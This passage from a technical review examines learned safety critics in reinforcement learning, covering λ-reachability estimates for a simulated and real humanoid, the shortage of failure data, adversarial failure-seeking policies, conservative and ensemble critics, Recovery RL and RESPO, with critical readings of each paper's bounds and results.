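The average horizon is 1/(1 − λ), which is 1 step at λ = 0 and 100 steps at λ = 0.99. Because the constant δ is below 1, the critic uses its own estimate less often after a long stretch of recording.

Leaving out the estimate is what makes the update a contraction. Take two candidate critics whose estimates differ by at most D. When the update leaves out the estimate, both get the same target. When it includes the estimate, their targets differ by at most D, because taking the minimum with the same recorded margins can't widen a gap. The gap after an update is therefore at most ρD, where

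ρ = E(δ^n) = (1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

This is below 1 whenever δ is. With λ and δ both at 0.99, ρ is about 0.50.

In the discounted reachability equation, moving γ towards 1 improves accuracy but weakens the contraction. Chen and colleagues can leave δ at 0.99 and raise λ instead, and they prove that the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. The effect shows in the earlier example of a certain crash, where the margin is 1 until the crash and −1 at the crash. Solving both equations exactly gives

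| Settings | Factor by which each update shrinks the gap | Steps before the crash at which the state still scores as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 69 or more |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 0.999 | 693 or more |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 167 or more |
| λ = 0.999, δ = 0.99 | 0.09 | 798 or more |

Raising λ improves the results in both columns. The critic still underestimates the probability of failure, because an update that leaves out the critic's estimate doesn't account for failures after the recorded stretch.

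However, as λ approaches 1, the critic hardly uses its own estimate, so it loses the benefit of pooling data and needs long recordings. Chen and colleagues cap the horizon at 200 steps, which lowers the average horizon at λ = 0.99 from 100 steps to about 69.

They also guard against false alarms by starting the critic with a high estimate of safety everywhere. They train two critics and use the higher estimate in each target, which keeps false alarms from spreading but makes the estimates even more optimistic.

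### Tests on a simulated humanoid

The experiments use the Unitree G1, the humanoid also used in SafeFall. Chen and colleagues trained walking policies, then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps per task, with random events that pushed them towards failure. On flat and rough ground, failure meant that the pelvis dropped below 20 cm or the body tilted more than 45 degrees. In a third task, the robot also had to avoid 50-gram balls thrown at its torso from 2 to 5 metres away.

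They compared their method with a one-step critic based on the discounted equation and a supervised critic trained on the lowest margin in the rest of each recording. The table gives the false-safe rate, the share of states leading to failure that the critic scored as safe:

| Critic | Simulation: flat | Simulation: rough | Simulation: balls | Real robot: flat | Real robot: balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
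| One-step, discounted | 49% | 60% | 60% | 45% | 72% |
| λ = 0 | 47% | 60% | 60% | 32% | 54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 32% | 45% | 48% | 19% | 48% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20% | 32% |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20% | 31% |
| Supervised | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 20% | 23% |

In simulation, the horizon clearly caused the difference in performance. The λ = 0 version differs from the λ = 0.99 version only in λ, and it did as badly as the discounted critic.

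But the result probably reflects learning speed more than the accuracy a one-step critic can eventually reach. Training in simulation lasted only 2,000 updates, and the target network moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every 10 updates, which amounts to about ten full replacements. If each replacement carries information back one step, as in the ten-state chain, information about a fall could travel back only about ten steps, although a network also generalises between similar states. A one-step critic with far more training might do much better.

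Bootstrapping still helped the long-horizon version. When Chen and colleagues lowered δ from 0.99 to 0.5, so that the critic rarely used its own estimate, the false-safe rate on flat ground rose from 0.2% to 18%.

They also measured how early the warning came. For each run that ended in failure, they divided the time from the first warning to the failure by the time from the start of the recording to the failure, so a warning at the first step scores 100% and a warning at the moment of failure scores 0%. On flat ground in simulation, λ-Reachability averaged 99.98% and the discounted critic 22%. A critic that always warned would score 100% and have a false-safe rate of zero, so neither measure penalises false alarms. Chen and colleagues' plots of overall accuracy, which does count false alarms, also favour the longer horizons.

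### Tests on the real robot

The hardware tests applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of a real G1 while people pushed it or threw balls at it, with a motion capture system tracking the ball. The false-safe rate on flat ground rose from 0.2% to 20%, even though the task was nominally the same. The supervised critic's rate also rose to 20%, so most of the increase probably comes from the move to hardware rather than the choice of target.

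On flat ground, shorter horizons did as well as long ones or slightly better. The average warning score was 84% for λ = 0.5 and 81% for λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that long-horizon training in simulation teaches the critic to rely on the future being predictable, which it isn't from noisy joint and tilt readings. The long horizon did better in the task with a tracked ball, whose path is smooth and predictable. The warning score there was 74% for λ = 0.99, 49% for λ = 0.5 and 14% for the discounted critic.

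This explanation is plausible, but the supervised critic's results count against it. That critic has the longest horizon, yet on flat ground it matched λ = 0.5 on both measures. The difference between 84% and 81% is also small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 12 percentage points for λ = 0.5.

The training settings suggest another reason. For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues added several terms to the loss of their own method, one of which trains the sign of the score as a classification. If the labels for this term come from the recorded outcomes, every version of the method, whatever its λ, learned from full trajectories. The extra terms and the second critic may also explain why λ = 0 did much better than the discounted critic on the real robot (32% against 45%), although the two were nearly equal in simulation. The fairest measure of the horizon's effect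 on flat ground is therefore the drop from 32% to 20%.

### When recordings end too soon

The supervised critic had the lowest false-safe rate in every simulated task and in the ball task on the real robot. Chen and colleagues treat it as an ideal that is rarely available, because it needs recordings that end in either failure or lasting safety. Their own data came close to meeting this requirement because a push is followed fairly quickly by a fall or a recovery, and they assume that a robot that is safe when its recording ends stays safe.

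If a recording stops half a second before a fall, treating it as failure-free labels all its states as safe. The supervised critic learns these wrong labels, and the evaluation counts its correct warnings as errors. The problem is worse when failures develop slowly, because more recordings stop before the outcome is known.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. In *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, Maystre and Russo (2022) apply the fixed-horizon recursion to the probability of survival, so that a patient's last observed state gets a prediction instead of a false label. On records of 312 patients with a rare liver disease, 55% of which ended before the event of interest, this method ranked patients by risk more accurately than training on the recorded outcomes did.

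Chen and colleagues did not test their method on recordings cut off early, where it should have the clearest advantage over supervised training. The closest evidence comes from a version with the horizon capped at 50 steps. In simulation, its false-safe rate stayed at 0.2% on flat ground and rose only from 6.2% to 7.5% in the ball task. The critic can therefore learn from fairly short stretches, at least when failures follow soon after a push.

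Their study also evaluates fixed walking policies without using the critic to improve them. They propose using the same targets to train a policy for safety, but old trajectories would then reflect earlier versions of the policy, and this problem would be worst for long horizons.

Designers can also train one critic of each kind. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) does this for emergency stops. One estimator learns from the recorded outcomes of a fixed stopping policy, and the other from a reachability recursion. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimate that it is feasible. Otherwise, it switches to a controller that softens the fall.

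## Learning from few failures

A critic needs some failures in its training data, whatever its training target, but a good policy produces almost none. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used about 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would add about three falls, far too few to train a network on.

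The share of failures in each training batch shrinks as well. Suppose a critic learns from random batches of 256 transitions. If 1% of the stored transitions are failures, 8% of the batches contain no failures, and if only 0.1% are failures, that figure rises to 77%.

A common remedy is to store failures separately, as Lipton and colleagues did for their fear model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) keep one buffer of safe transitions and one of unsafe transitions for a four-legged robot, and draw a fixed share of each batch from each, so the critic keeps training on old kinds of failure. They expect this to help calibration, but, as with the fear model, the scores are too high to read as probabilities unless the designer corrects for the fixed ratio. If half of each batch is unsafe but only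 1% of real states are, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 8%. Stored failures also come from earlier, worse policies, and replaying them more often adds no information about how the present policy fails.

### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that as a policy gets safer, it produces fewer failures to learn from, so its critic gets less accurate. The less accurate critic then makes the policy less safe. They call this the safety paradox. Sparse rewards don't cause the same problem, because an agent that gets better at earning a rare reward also collects more examples of it.

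Their critic learns the discounted failure score F(s) = E(γ^N), where N is the number of steps until the first failure. For the analysis, they assume that the estimate F̂ is a plain average of γ^N over K independent runs from the same state. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E|F̂ − F| / F ≤ |ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

Both terms grow with the spread of the time to failure, and the last one also grows with its mean. Yang and colleagues call a policy safer in a state if its next step is less likely to reduce the distance to failure. A safer policy takes longer to fail on average, and they prove separately that the spread grows too. An agent far from failure has to cross every smaller distance before it fails, and each crossing adds variation to the total time. A safer policy moves away from failure more often, so it has more crossings to repeat.

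Their example is a random walk towards a failure. It is a good test of the bound because its exact error is easy to calculate. The figures below assume the walk starts 10 steps from failure, with K = 100 and γ = 0.97, the discount factor in their experiments.

| Chance of stepping towards failure | Mean steps to failure | Standard deviation | Upper bound on relative error | Actual standard error, relative |
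|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 521% | 6% |

A growing upper bound is weak evidence that the error itself grows. The error does grow here, so the argument's conclusion is correct in this case, but it grows by a factor of about eight while the bound grows by a factor of about 300. At 521%, the bound is uninformative, because the expected relative error of an average like this can never exceed 200%. The bound's last term also doesn't depend on K, although the real error shrinks as runs are added.

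The bound concerns relative error, and absolute error can fall even as relative error rises. Suppose an agent's constant risk of failure drops from 1% to 0.1% per step. With 100 runs, the relative standard error of the score rises from 11% to 39%, but the absolute standard error falls from 0.028 to 0.012. An agent that compares the score with a fixed threshold depends on the absolute error.

The proof about the spread covers only some states. Failure must be certain under both policies, since otherwise the mean time to failure is infinite. The state must also be far from failure, and each step must have at least a 50% chance of moving closer to it. These conditions exclude policies that usually move away from danger and states from which the agent might never fail, which are the cases a designer of a nearly safe agent cares about most. Yang and colleagues train bootstrapped critics, but they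 extend the argument to them only informally.

### A second policy that seeks failures

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Yang and colleagues train a second policy solely to violate the constraints, by maximising the failure score from its own critic. Whenever more than 95% of recent states score as safe, this second policy collects half of the new data. The total amount of data stays the same.

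Data from the second policy would mislead the original policy's critic, because it shows what happens to an agent that is trying to fail. The learner corrects for this with importance weights. For a state and action at step t of a run by the second policy π_d, the weight is

w = ( π(a₀|s₀) / π_d(a₀|s₀) ) × … × ( π(a_t|s_t) / π_d(a_t|s_t) )

The weight is small when the route includes actions that the original policy π would rarely take. If the second policy was twice as likely as π to choose each of ten actions, the weight is 1/1,024. An exact correction would compare how often the two policies reach the state by any route, but that can't be computed in practice, so the method uses only the route taken.

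Products of this kind quickly become too small to represent. To slow this down, Yang and colleagues limit the two policies' Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their limit of 5 is loose, because at that divergence the logarithm of the weight falls by an average of 5 per step. After ten steps, a typical weight is about 10⁻²² and the sample has no effect. Either the policies stay much closer than the limit allows, or the useful failures come early in the runs. Doubling the limit to 10 raised the average cost on eight tasks from 0.3% to 6.0% of an unconstrained learner's cost.

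The main tests used 14 tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In eight of them, a point robot or a car navigates among hazards, and in the other six, a simulated body has to stay below a speed limit. Each of the nine methods trained for 2 million steps with five seeds. Averaged over the tasks, the method with the second policy had the fewest steps in violation per episode. Also on average, it and the same algorithm without the second policy nearly tied for the highest return.

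The informative comparison is between those two policies. When the point robot had to reach a goal, the second policy reduced the cost per episode from 0.61 to 0.09, while the return fell from 26.5 to 25.8. For the humanoid, the cost fell from 0.09 to 0.01. When the point robot had to push a box, the cost fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the standard deviations between seeds were 0.52 and 0.67, so this difference could be chance.

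Without the second policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the replay buffer in nearly every task by the last tenth of training. With it, the share was about ten times higher in most tasks. Yang and colleagues also measured the critics' errors on 100,000 states in four of the navigation tasks, using recorded runs to compute the true scores. The errors clustered around zero with the second policy and were much more spread out without it.

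A critic with more failures in its data is more accurate, at least on these four tasks. The experiment doesn't test whether a critic gets worse as its policy gets safer, because it compares finished critics instead of tracking one critic's error during training. The version without the second policy did have sudden jumps in cost late in training, as expected from the paradox, but other kinds of instability could also cause them.

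More failures do not always improve the results. Starting the second policy when 90% of states scored as safe lowered the average cost to 0.001, while waiting until 98% raised it to 0.007. Starting at 50% raised it to 0.020, and nearly all of that cost came from one task in which a car pushes a box. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much of the data in the 50% case came from the wrong policy.

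The remedy also needs a simulator. In plots of its path, the second policy drives straight through the hazards that the original policy steers around. Yang and colleagues intend the method for training in simulation, with only the final policy running on a real machine. The method can't help an agent that has to learn in the real world, and it can't produce failures that the simulator doesn't model.

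### Searching for failures in a finished agent

The shortage of failures also affects testing. An engineer who tests random starting positions needs more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, which is longer than the training took. Uesato and colleagues proposed choosing the tests with a failure predictor, which estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition, such as the shape of a race track or the angles of the humanoid's joints. The predictor is therefore a safety critic for the first state only.

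The finished agent fails too rarely to train the predictor, but it failed often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on those earlier episodes, with the stage of training as an extra input. The method assumes that the same situations are difficult for weak and strong versions of an agent. Suppose the failure probability is g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard the starting condition x is and h measures how weak the agent θ is. The predictor can then learn g from the many failures of weak agents. It doesn't need an accurate h to rank starting conditions by difficulty, because h is the same for all of them when the agent is fixed.

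To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. To estimate how often the agent fails, the tester samples each condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability. This would minimise the variance of the estimate if the predictor were exact. A condition with a predicted risk of 0.04 gets 20 times as many tests as one with 0.0001, and each of its failures counts one twentieth as much. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictor is wrong, as long as every condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected.

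| Task | Episodes to find a failure: random | Guided | Episodes to estimate the failure rate: random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The last two columns give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. The gain is smaller for these estimates because the tester has to cover every kind of failure instead of finding one. For the humanoid, replaying the starting positions that had caused falls during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. This method found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those positions.

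The predictor also helped choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had no failures in 500,000 episodes of random testing, which left no basis for ranking them. The version chosen using the guided estimate was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The method can miss failures that only the strong agent has. If the predictor rates the starting conditions that cause such a failure as safe, the tester rarely tries them, and a limited number of tests will usually underestimate the failure rate, even though the method is unbiased. Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk by raising the predicted failure probability for starting conditions unlike any in the training data.

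Later methods let the adversary act throughout the run. Yang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Feng and colleagues in which adversarial policies create difficult traffic for testing autonomous vehicles. Their own failure-seeking policy goes further by changing the agent's own actions, so it can produce failures that the original agent would almost never cause. This is why the importance weights are necessary. If a test changes only the starting condition, any failure it finds is a real failure of the original agent.

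### Assuming danger where data are thin

A designer who can't collect more failures can train the critic to overestimate danger. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this for agents that have to learn without many accidents. (Srinivasan and colleagues instead pre-train their critic where failures are tolerable.) The critic minimises

½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )² + α · ( average of Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a_π) )

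Here a is the recorded action, and a_π is an action the current policy would choose in the same state. The squared error is the ordinary bootstrapped loss. The other term lowers the estimated danger of recorded actions and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. The method adapts conservative Q-learning, which learns from fixed data sets and is designed to underestimate reward.

If the critic is a simple table, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

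Q(s, a) = target + α · ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

β(a | s) is the share of the recorded data from state s in which the agent took action a. With α = 0.5, the value that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, an action that the policy now takes twice as often as the data does gets an extra 0.5, and one that it takes half as often loses 0.25. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's own actions, but it can underestimate the danger of actions that the policy has moved away from. If the policy and the data agree, the extra term vanishes, however few failures the data contain.

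The critic also screens actions during training. The agent draws up to 100 actions until one scores below a threshold, and if none does, it takes the one with the lowest score. Under these rules, Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γm/(1 − γ)²

χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ the critic's average overestimate. δ limits the KL divergence between successive policies, and m is the largest amount by which the new policy's actions change the expected failure score in any state. The overestimate has to be large enough to cancel the last term, which allows for the new policy visiting different states.

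At the published settings, the critic can't overestimate by enough to cancel the bound's last term. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and the worst-case m of 2 that the proof uses, that term is about 2,800. Cancelling it requires an overestimate of about 28, but the critic's score can't exceed 1. Even an overestimate of 1 would be enough only if the limit on policy changes were about 800 times stricter. The true m may be far below 2, but nobody can calculate it before the update. The bound explains why overestimation and small policy changes both help, but it provides no guarantee for the agents in the experiments.

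Those agents still did well on five simulated tasks, which were steering a point robot and a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm (in one task without toppling it, in another without leaving a marked area), and walking on four legs. The conservative critic cut failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Two of those methods, one an ensemble of 20 critics based on *Leave no Trace*, also came close to zero failures, but later. Even with the permitted failure probability set to 0, the agents failed quite often at first, because a new critic has too little data to estimate risk accurately. For the car, 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe in advance reduced these failures considerably.

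The results were nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which is odd because α is supposed to control the degree of pessimism. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from screening actions or limiting policy changes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, added the same loss term to a distributional cost critic. Their agent draws several actions and always carries out the one with the lowest estimated cost. On two Safety Gym navigation tasks, it had the highest return and fewer violations during training than five other methods. Combining the loss term with this way of choosing actions could make underestimates worse. When the critic underestimates an action's cost, the agent is more likely to choose and record it, and the loss term then lowers the estimate further, while only the observed costs raise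 it.

### Does pessimism make agents timid?

If a critic overestimates danger everywhere, the agent avoids safe actions. Overestimation can also make the boundary of the dangerous region hard to detect. A policy uses the gradient of the estimated cost, meaning how the estimate changes as the action changes, to learn which way to move. If every action near a hazard scores close to the maximum, the gradient is nearly zero and the policy learns little about how to get away.

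Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to concentrate pessimism where the critic knows little and the predicted cost is high. Their Uncertain Safety Critic works in four steps:

1. For each sample, compute the gradient g of the critic's output with respect to its parameters, and from it the uncertainty u = gᵀ( Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + dI )⁻¹g. The sum runs over the batch, I is the identity matrix, and d is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The result is large when the other samples in the batch do little to pin down the critic's output at this one.
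2. Set the weight of the conservative term to log(1 + u), and double it if the predicted cost is above the batch average.
3. Update the critic with the weighted loss.
4. Take the most uncertain samples, estimate a cost for each from its nearest neighbours with confident predictions, and train the critic towards these estimates in small steps.

In Bethell and colleagues' published formula, the conservative term raises the estimated cost of the recorded action and lowers that of random alternatives, the reverse of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. Bethell and colleagues don't comment on the difference. The formula could contain a misprint, but if it doesn't, the pessimism applies to actions the agent has tried rather than to untried ones.

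They report about 40% fewer safety violations and 83% less error in the cost gradient. The results for the three critics, with the permitted cost for each task, were:

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic: reward | Cost | Conservative: reward | Cost | Uncertain: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.60 | 1.02 | 6.56 | 1.03 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 7.54 | 5.65 | 8.65 | 5.28 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
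| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.12 | 5.96 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 2.48 | 4.04 | 6.45 | 6.49 | 7.69 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 1.98 | 3.18 | −1.53 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 | 0.32 | 4.13 | 2.71 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues illustrate the 40% figure with CarButton1, where the new critic reduced the cost from 9.50 to 6.01. But 9.50 is the cost of an agent with no safety critic, and the conservative critic reduced it further, to 5.57. The new critic had a lower cost than the ordinary critic on only three of the six tasks, and it exceeded the permitted cost on four.

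Its advantage is in reward. It earned more reward than the conservative critic on four tasks and had a lower cost on five, although many of these differences are small relative to the standard deviations. The table also weakens the original complaint, since the conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary one on four tasks. On CarButton2, the ordinary critic was by far the most cautious of the three.

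The 83% figure has firmer support, though it comes from a single task. On a map of CarGoal2, the mean squared error of the cost gradient was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. Uniform pessimism blurred the hazard boundaries, consistent with the objection. The conservative critic was still the most accurate about the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the new critic.

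### Combining several critics

Designers can also make cost estimates more pessimistic by using an ensemble of separately trained critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history without retraining. It uses the highest cost estimate in the ensemble, so that one critic's underestimate is less likely to let a dangerous action through. Ju and colleagues instead average the most pessimistic estimates in the ensemble (a CVaR), which depends less on a single outlier.

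Taking the maximum over an ensemble of critics raises the cost estimate by an amount that depends on the number of critics and how much they disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed around the true cost, the maximum of two critics is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the maximum of 20 by 1.87. Where the critics agree, the maximum adds no pessimism. Taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the disagreement as McCarthy and colleagues do for exploration, lowers the estimate instead.

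Taking the maximum over critics in the training target has a stronger effect than taking it only when choosing actions, because bootstrapping carries the bias from step to step. With γ = 0.99, an upward bias of 0.01 in every target can add up to nearly 1 over many steps. The shielding method keeps the bias moderate by taking the maximum of only two randomly drawn critics in its targets.

The policy searches for low-cost actions, so it favours those with underestimated cost, which biases the cost estimates downward. Li and colleagues therefore drop the lowest cost quantiles. They also drop the highest quantiles of the reward critics, because the policy favours actions with overestimated reward.

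An ensemble can't make up for missing failures if all its members learn from the same data. Where the data contain no failures, every member's estimate may be near zero, and so the maximum is too. The conservative loss term doesn't depend on disagreement between members, so it can still raise the estimate there, provided the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones.

Another option is to make the policy, rather than the critic, cautious. *SHAPO* (2026) chooses policy updates that still work well after small adverse changes to the policy's parameters. Added to several existing methods on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, it reduced both the total number of failures during training and the frequency of very costly episodes. Applying the technique to the critic affected safe exploration less than applying it to the policy.

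## Turning the estimate into a decision

The simplest way to use a critic's score is to set a threshold, as in a safety filter, which lets an action through only if its score is low enough. Otherwise, the filter can draw another action from the same policy, as Srinivasan and colleagues did in 2020, or hand control to a backup policy. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first searches, in a fixed number of gradient steps, for the closest action that the critic scores as safe, and uses the backup policy only if this search fails. Designers can also use the score during training, as a penalty or a constraint on the policy, instead of filtering the agent's actions.

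Drawing again helps only if the policy sometimes proposes safe actions. A backup policy can brake even when the task policy never would.

### Recovery RL: handing over control

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy minimises the score of a safety critic, which estimates the discounted failure probability. When the task policy proposes an action a, the agent follows the rule

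carry out a if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, otherwise carry out the recovery policy's action

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded data that include deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements. Of the 20,000 recorded transitions, 363 contained violations. The recordings don't have to include successful attempts at the task. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning once the task begins.

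When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy's replay buffer stores the action the task policy proposed, together with what happened after the recovery action. The task policy can then learn that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely lifted the block.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They measured the ratio of successes plus one to violations plus one. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Four of the five earlier methods used the same pre-trained critic, so the advantage probably comes from how Recovery RL uses the critic's score. The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare, because an agent's first violation halves it.

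The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot. It had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but each method had only three runs, and the comparison included only an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

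| Task | Recovery policy trained directly on the critic | Recovery by planning with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting the block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting the block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

A high percentage means the critic usually gave a warning, but the recovery policy failed or the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation. Planning worked much better than the directly trained policy on the two block tasks, perhaps because planning compensates for errors in the critic.

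Warnings might come late because of the discount factors, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, and the thresholds, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. With a discount factor of γ, an exact critic scores a violation that is certain to happen in n steps as γⁿ, so these filters would react only two to eight steps before it. Higher discount factors spread the risk estimates so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

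### RESPO: constraining the policy

A filter corrects a policy that may keep proposing dangerous actions, whereas a constraint during training is meant to change the policy itself. Training usually enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight on cost, as in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. If the permitted cost is zero, states where failure is unavoidable keep raising λ, and the agent stops pursuing reward even where it could do so safely.

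Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tackle this problem with RESPO. It learns p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will enter the failure set at some point after s. Its training uses the same discounted recursion as the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, so p also underestimates distant failures. The policy then maximises the average of

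(1 − p) · (V − λV_c) − p · V_c

Here V is the expected total reward and V_c the expected total cost, both discounted. Where p is near 0, the policy is trained to increase reward while the multiplier pushes its cost towards zero, but where p is near 1, the reward drops out and the policy is trained only to reduce cost.

Minimising the total cost favours policies that return to safety. Suppose every step in the failure set costs 1, and one policy leaves it after 10 steps while another stays forever. The method of Yu and colleagues minimises the worst violation in such states, which is 1 for both policies, so it does not favour the first. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted costs are 9.6 and 100. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, with γ close enough to 1, the policy with the lowest total cost returns to the safe region whenever some policy can. This is useful when the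 failure is breaking a speed limit, because the agent can slow down again, but not when the failure is an explosion.

The estimate p should describe the safest policy, but it is learned from the current one. Ganai and colleagues resolve this by using four learning speeds, with the reward and cost critics fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally λ. By the time p changes much, the policy has adapted to the current λ. If λ is large, that policy is close to the safest one, so p approaches the right value. They prove that, under these conditions, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum.

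The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and networks that can represent the exact values. Each learning rate must also become negligible compared with the next faster one. In the experiments, the rates started at 0.001, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005, and all fell linearly to zero, so each stayed only two to about three times slower than the one before. The multiplier also has to be very large. Ganai and colleagues give a sufficient size of

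λ > r_max / ( (1 − γ) · γ^T · H · P )

where T is the episode length, H the smallest difference between two costs, and P the smallest probability of reaching a sampled state. With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, P = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, λ would have to exceed 230 million.

RESPO was tested against seven other safety methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs of 9 million steps each. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to run while staying on one side of a line, RESPO had the highest reward of the safety methods and no violations. When a point robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the method of Yu and colleagues got slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. A standard Lagrangian method also got more reward than RESPO on a drone task, with several times the violations. RESPO did not eliminate violations on every task, and its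 guarantees don't cover the training period.

In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel without hitting the walls, while staying at least 0.5 metres apart and preferably within 0.8 metres of each other. RESPO got both drones through without hitting the walls, and broke the distance limits only briefly. The three baselines hit the walls. Their objectives could not rank the constraints, so the result shows the value of ranking them more than it shows the accuracy of p.

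The reward fell by about half when p learned ten times faster or slower, and almost to zero when the factor was 100. When p learns too fast, it tracks the current policy instead of the safest one. Failure then seems unavoidable from any state where the current policy fails, and the objective gives no weight to reward there even if a better policy could stay safe.

### The feedback between critic and policy

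The critic estimates how likely the agent is to fail under one policy. Using that estimate to choose actions changes the policy, so the estimate no longer describes how the agent behaves.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a narrow walkway or a long detour. Its task policy makes it run on the walkway, where it falls 40% of the time, so a critic trained on this policy scores the turn onto the walkway as 0.4. Engineers then add a filter with a threshold of 0.1 and a backup policy that walks slowly and falls only 2% of the time. The filter would switch the robot to the backup policy on the walkway, so the true risk of the turn is now 2%. But the filter still uses the old score and blocks the turn. The estimate is 20 times too high, and the robot never collects the data that would correct it.

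The critic can also underestimate risk. If it learned from the filtered robot, it estimates a 2% risk for the turn. When engineers remove the filter, the robot runs again and the true risk is 40%. A multiplier can cause the same error more gradually, because low risk estimates let λ fall and the policy speeds up before the critic has learned the new risk.

In this example, the estimate of a critic that scores only states would never settle. If the critic scores the walkway at 0.4, the filter makes the robot walk, and the risk falls to 0.02. Once the critic has learned this, the filter lets the robot run, and the risk rises to 0.4 again. A critic that scores state-action pairs avoids the cycle, because running on the walkway has a risk of 0.4 whether or not the filter allows it.

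Training the critic on the filtered agent's runs makes its estimate match that agent's risk of failure again. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, and Ju and colleagues alternate between collecting filtered runs and updating the critic and the policy. In the walkway example, the score would fall to 0.02 if the robot sometimes tried the turn. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using the actions of a backup policy that minimises harm to compute the critic's training target. The target then doesn't depend on the task policy, although the states in the training data still do.

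Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly a filter can fail when the policy changes. Their filter uses a learned model of the dynamics instead of a safety critic, with a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the model's errors. The margin covered 94% to 96% of errors on new runs of the policy that had collected the data, but as little as 3% on policies produced by reinforcement learning.

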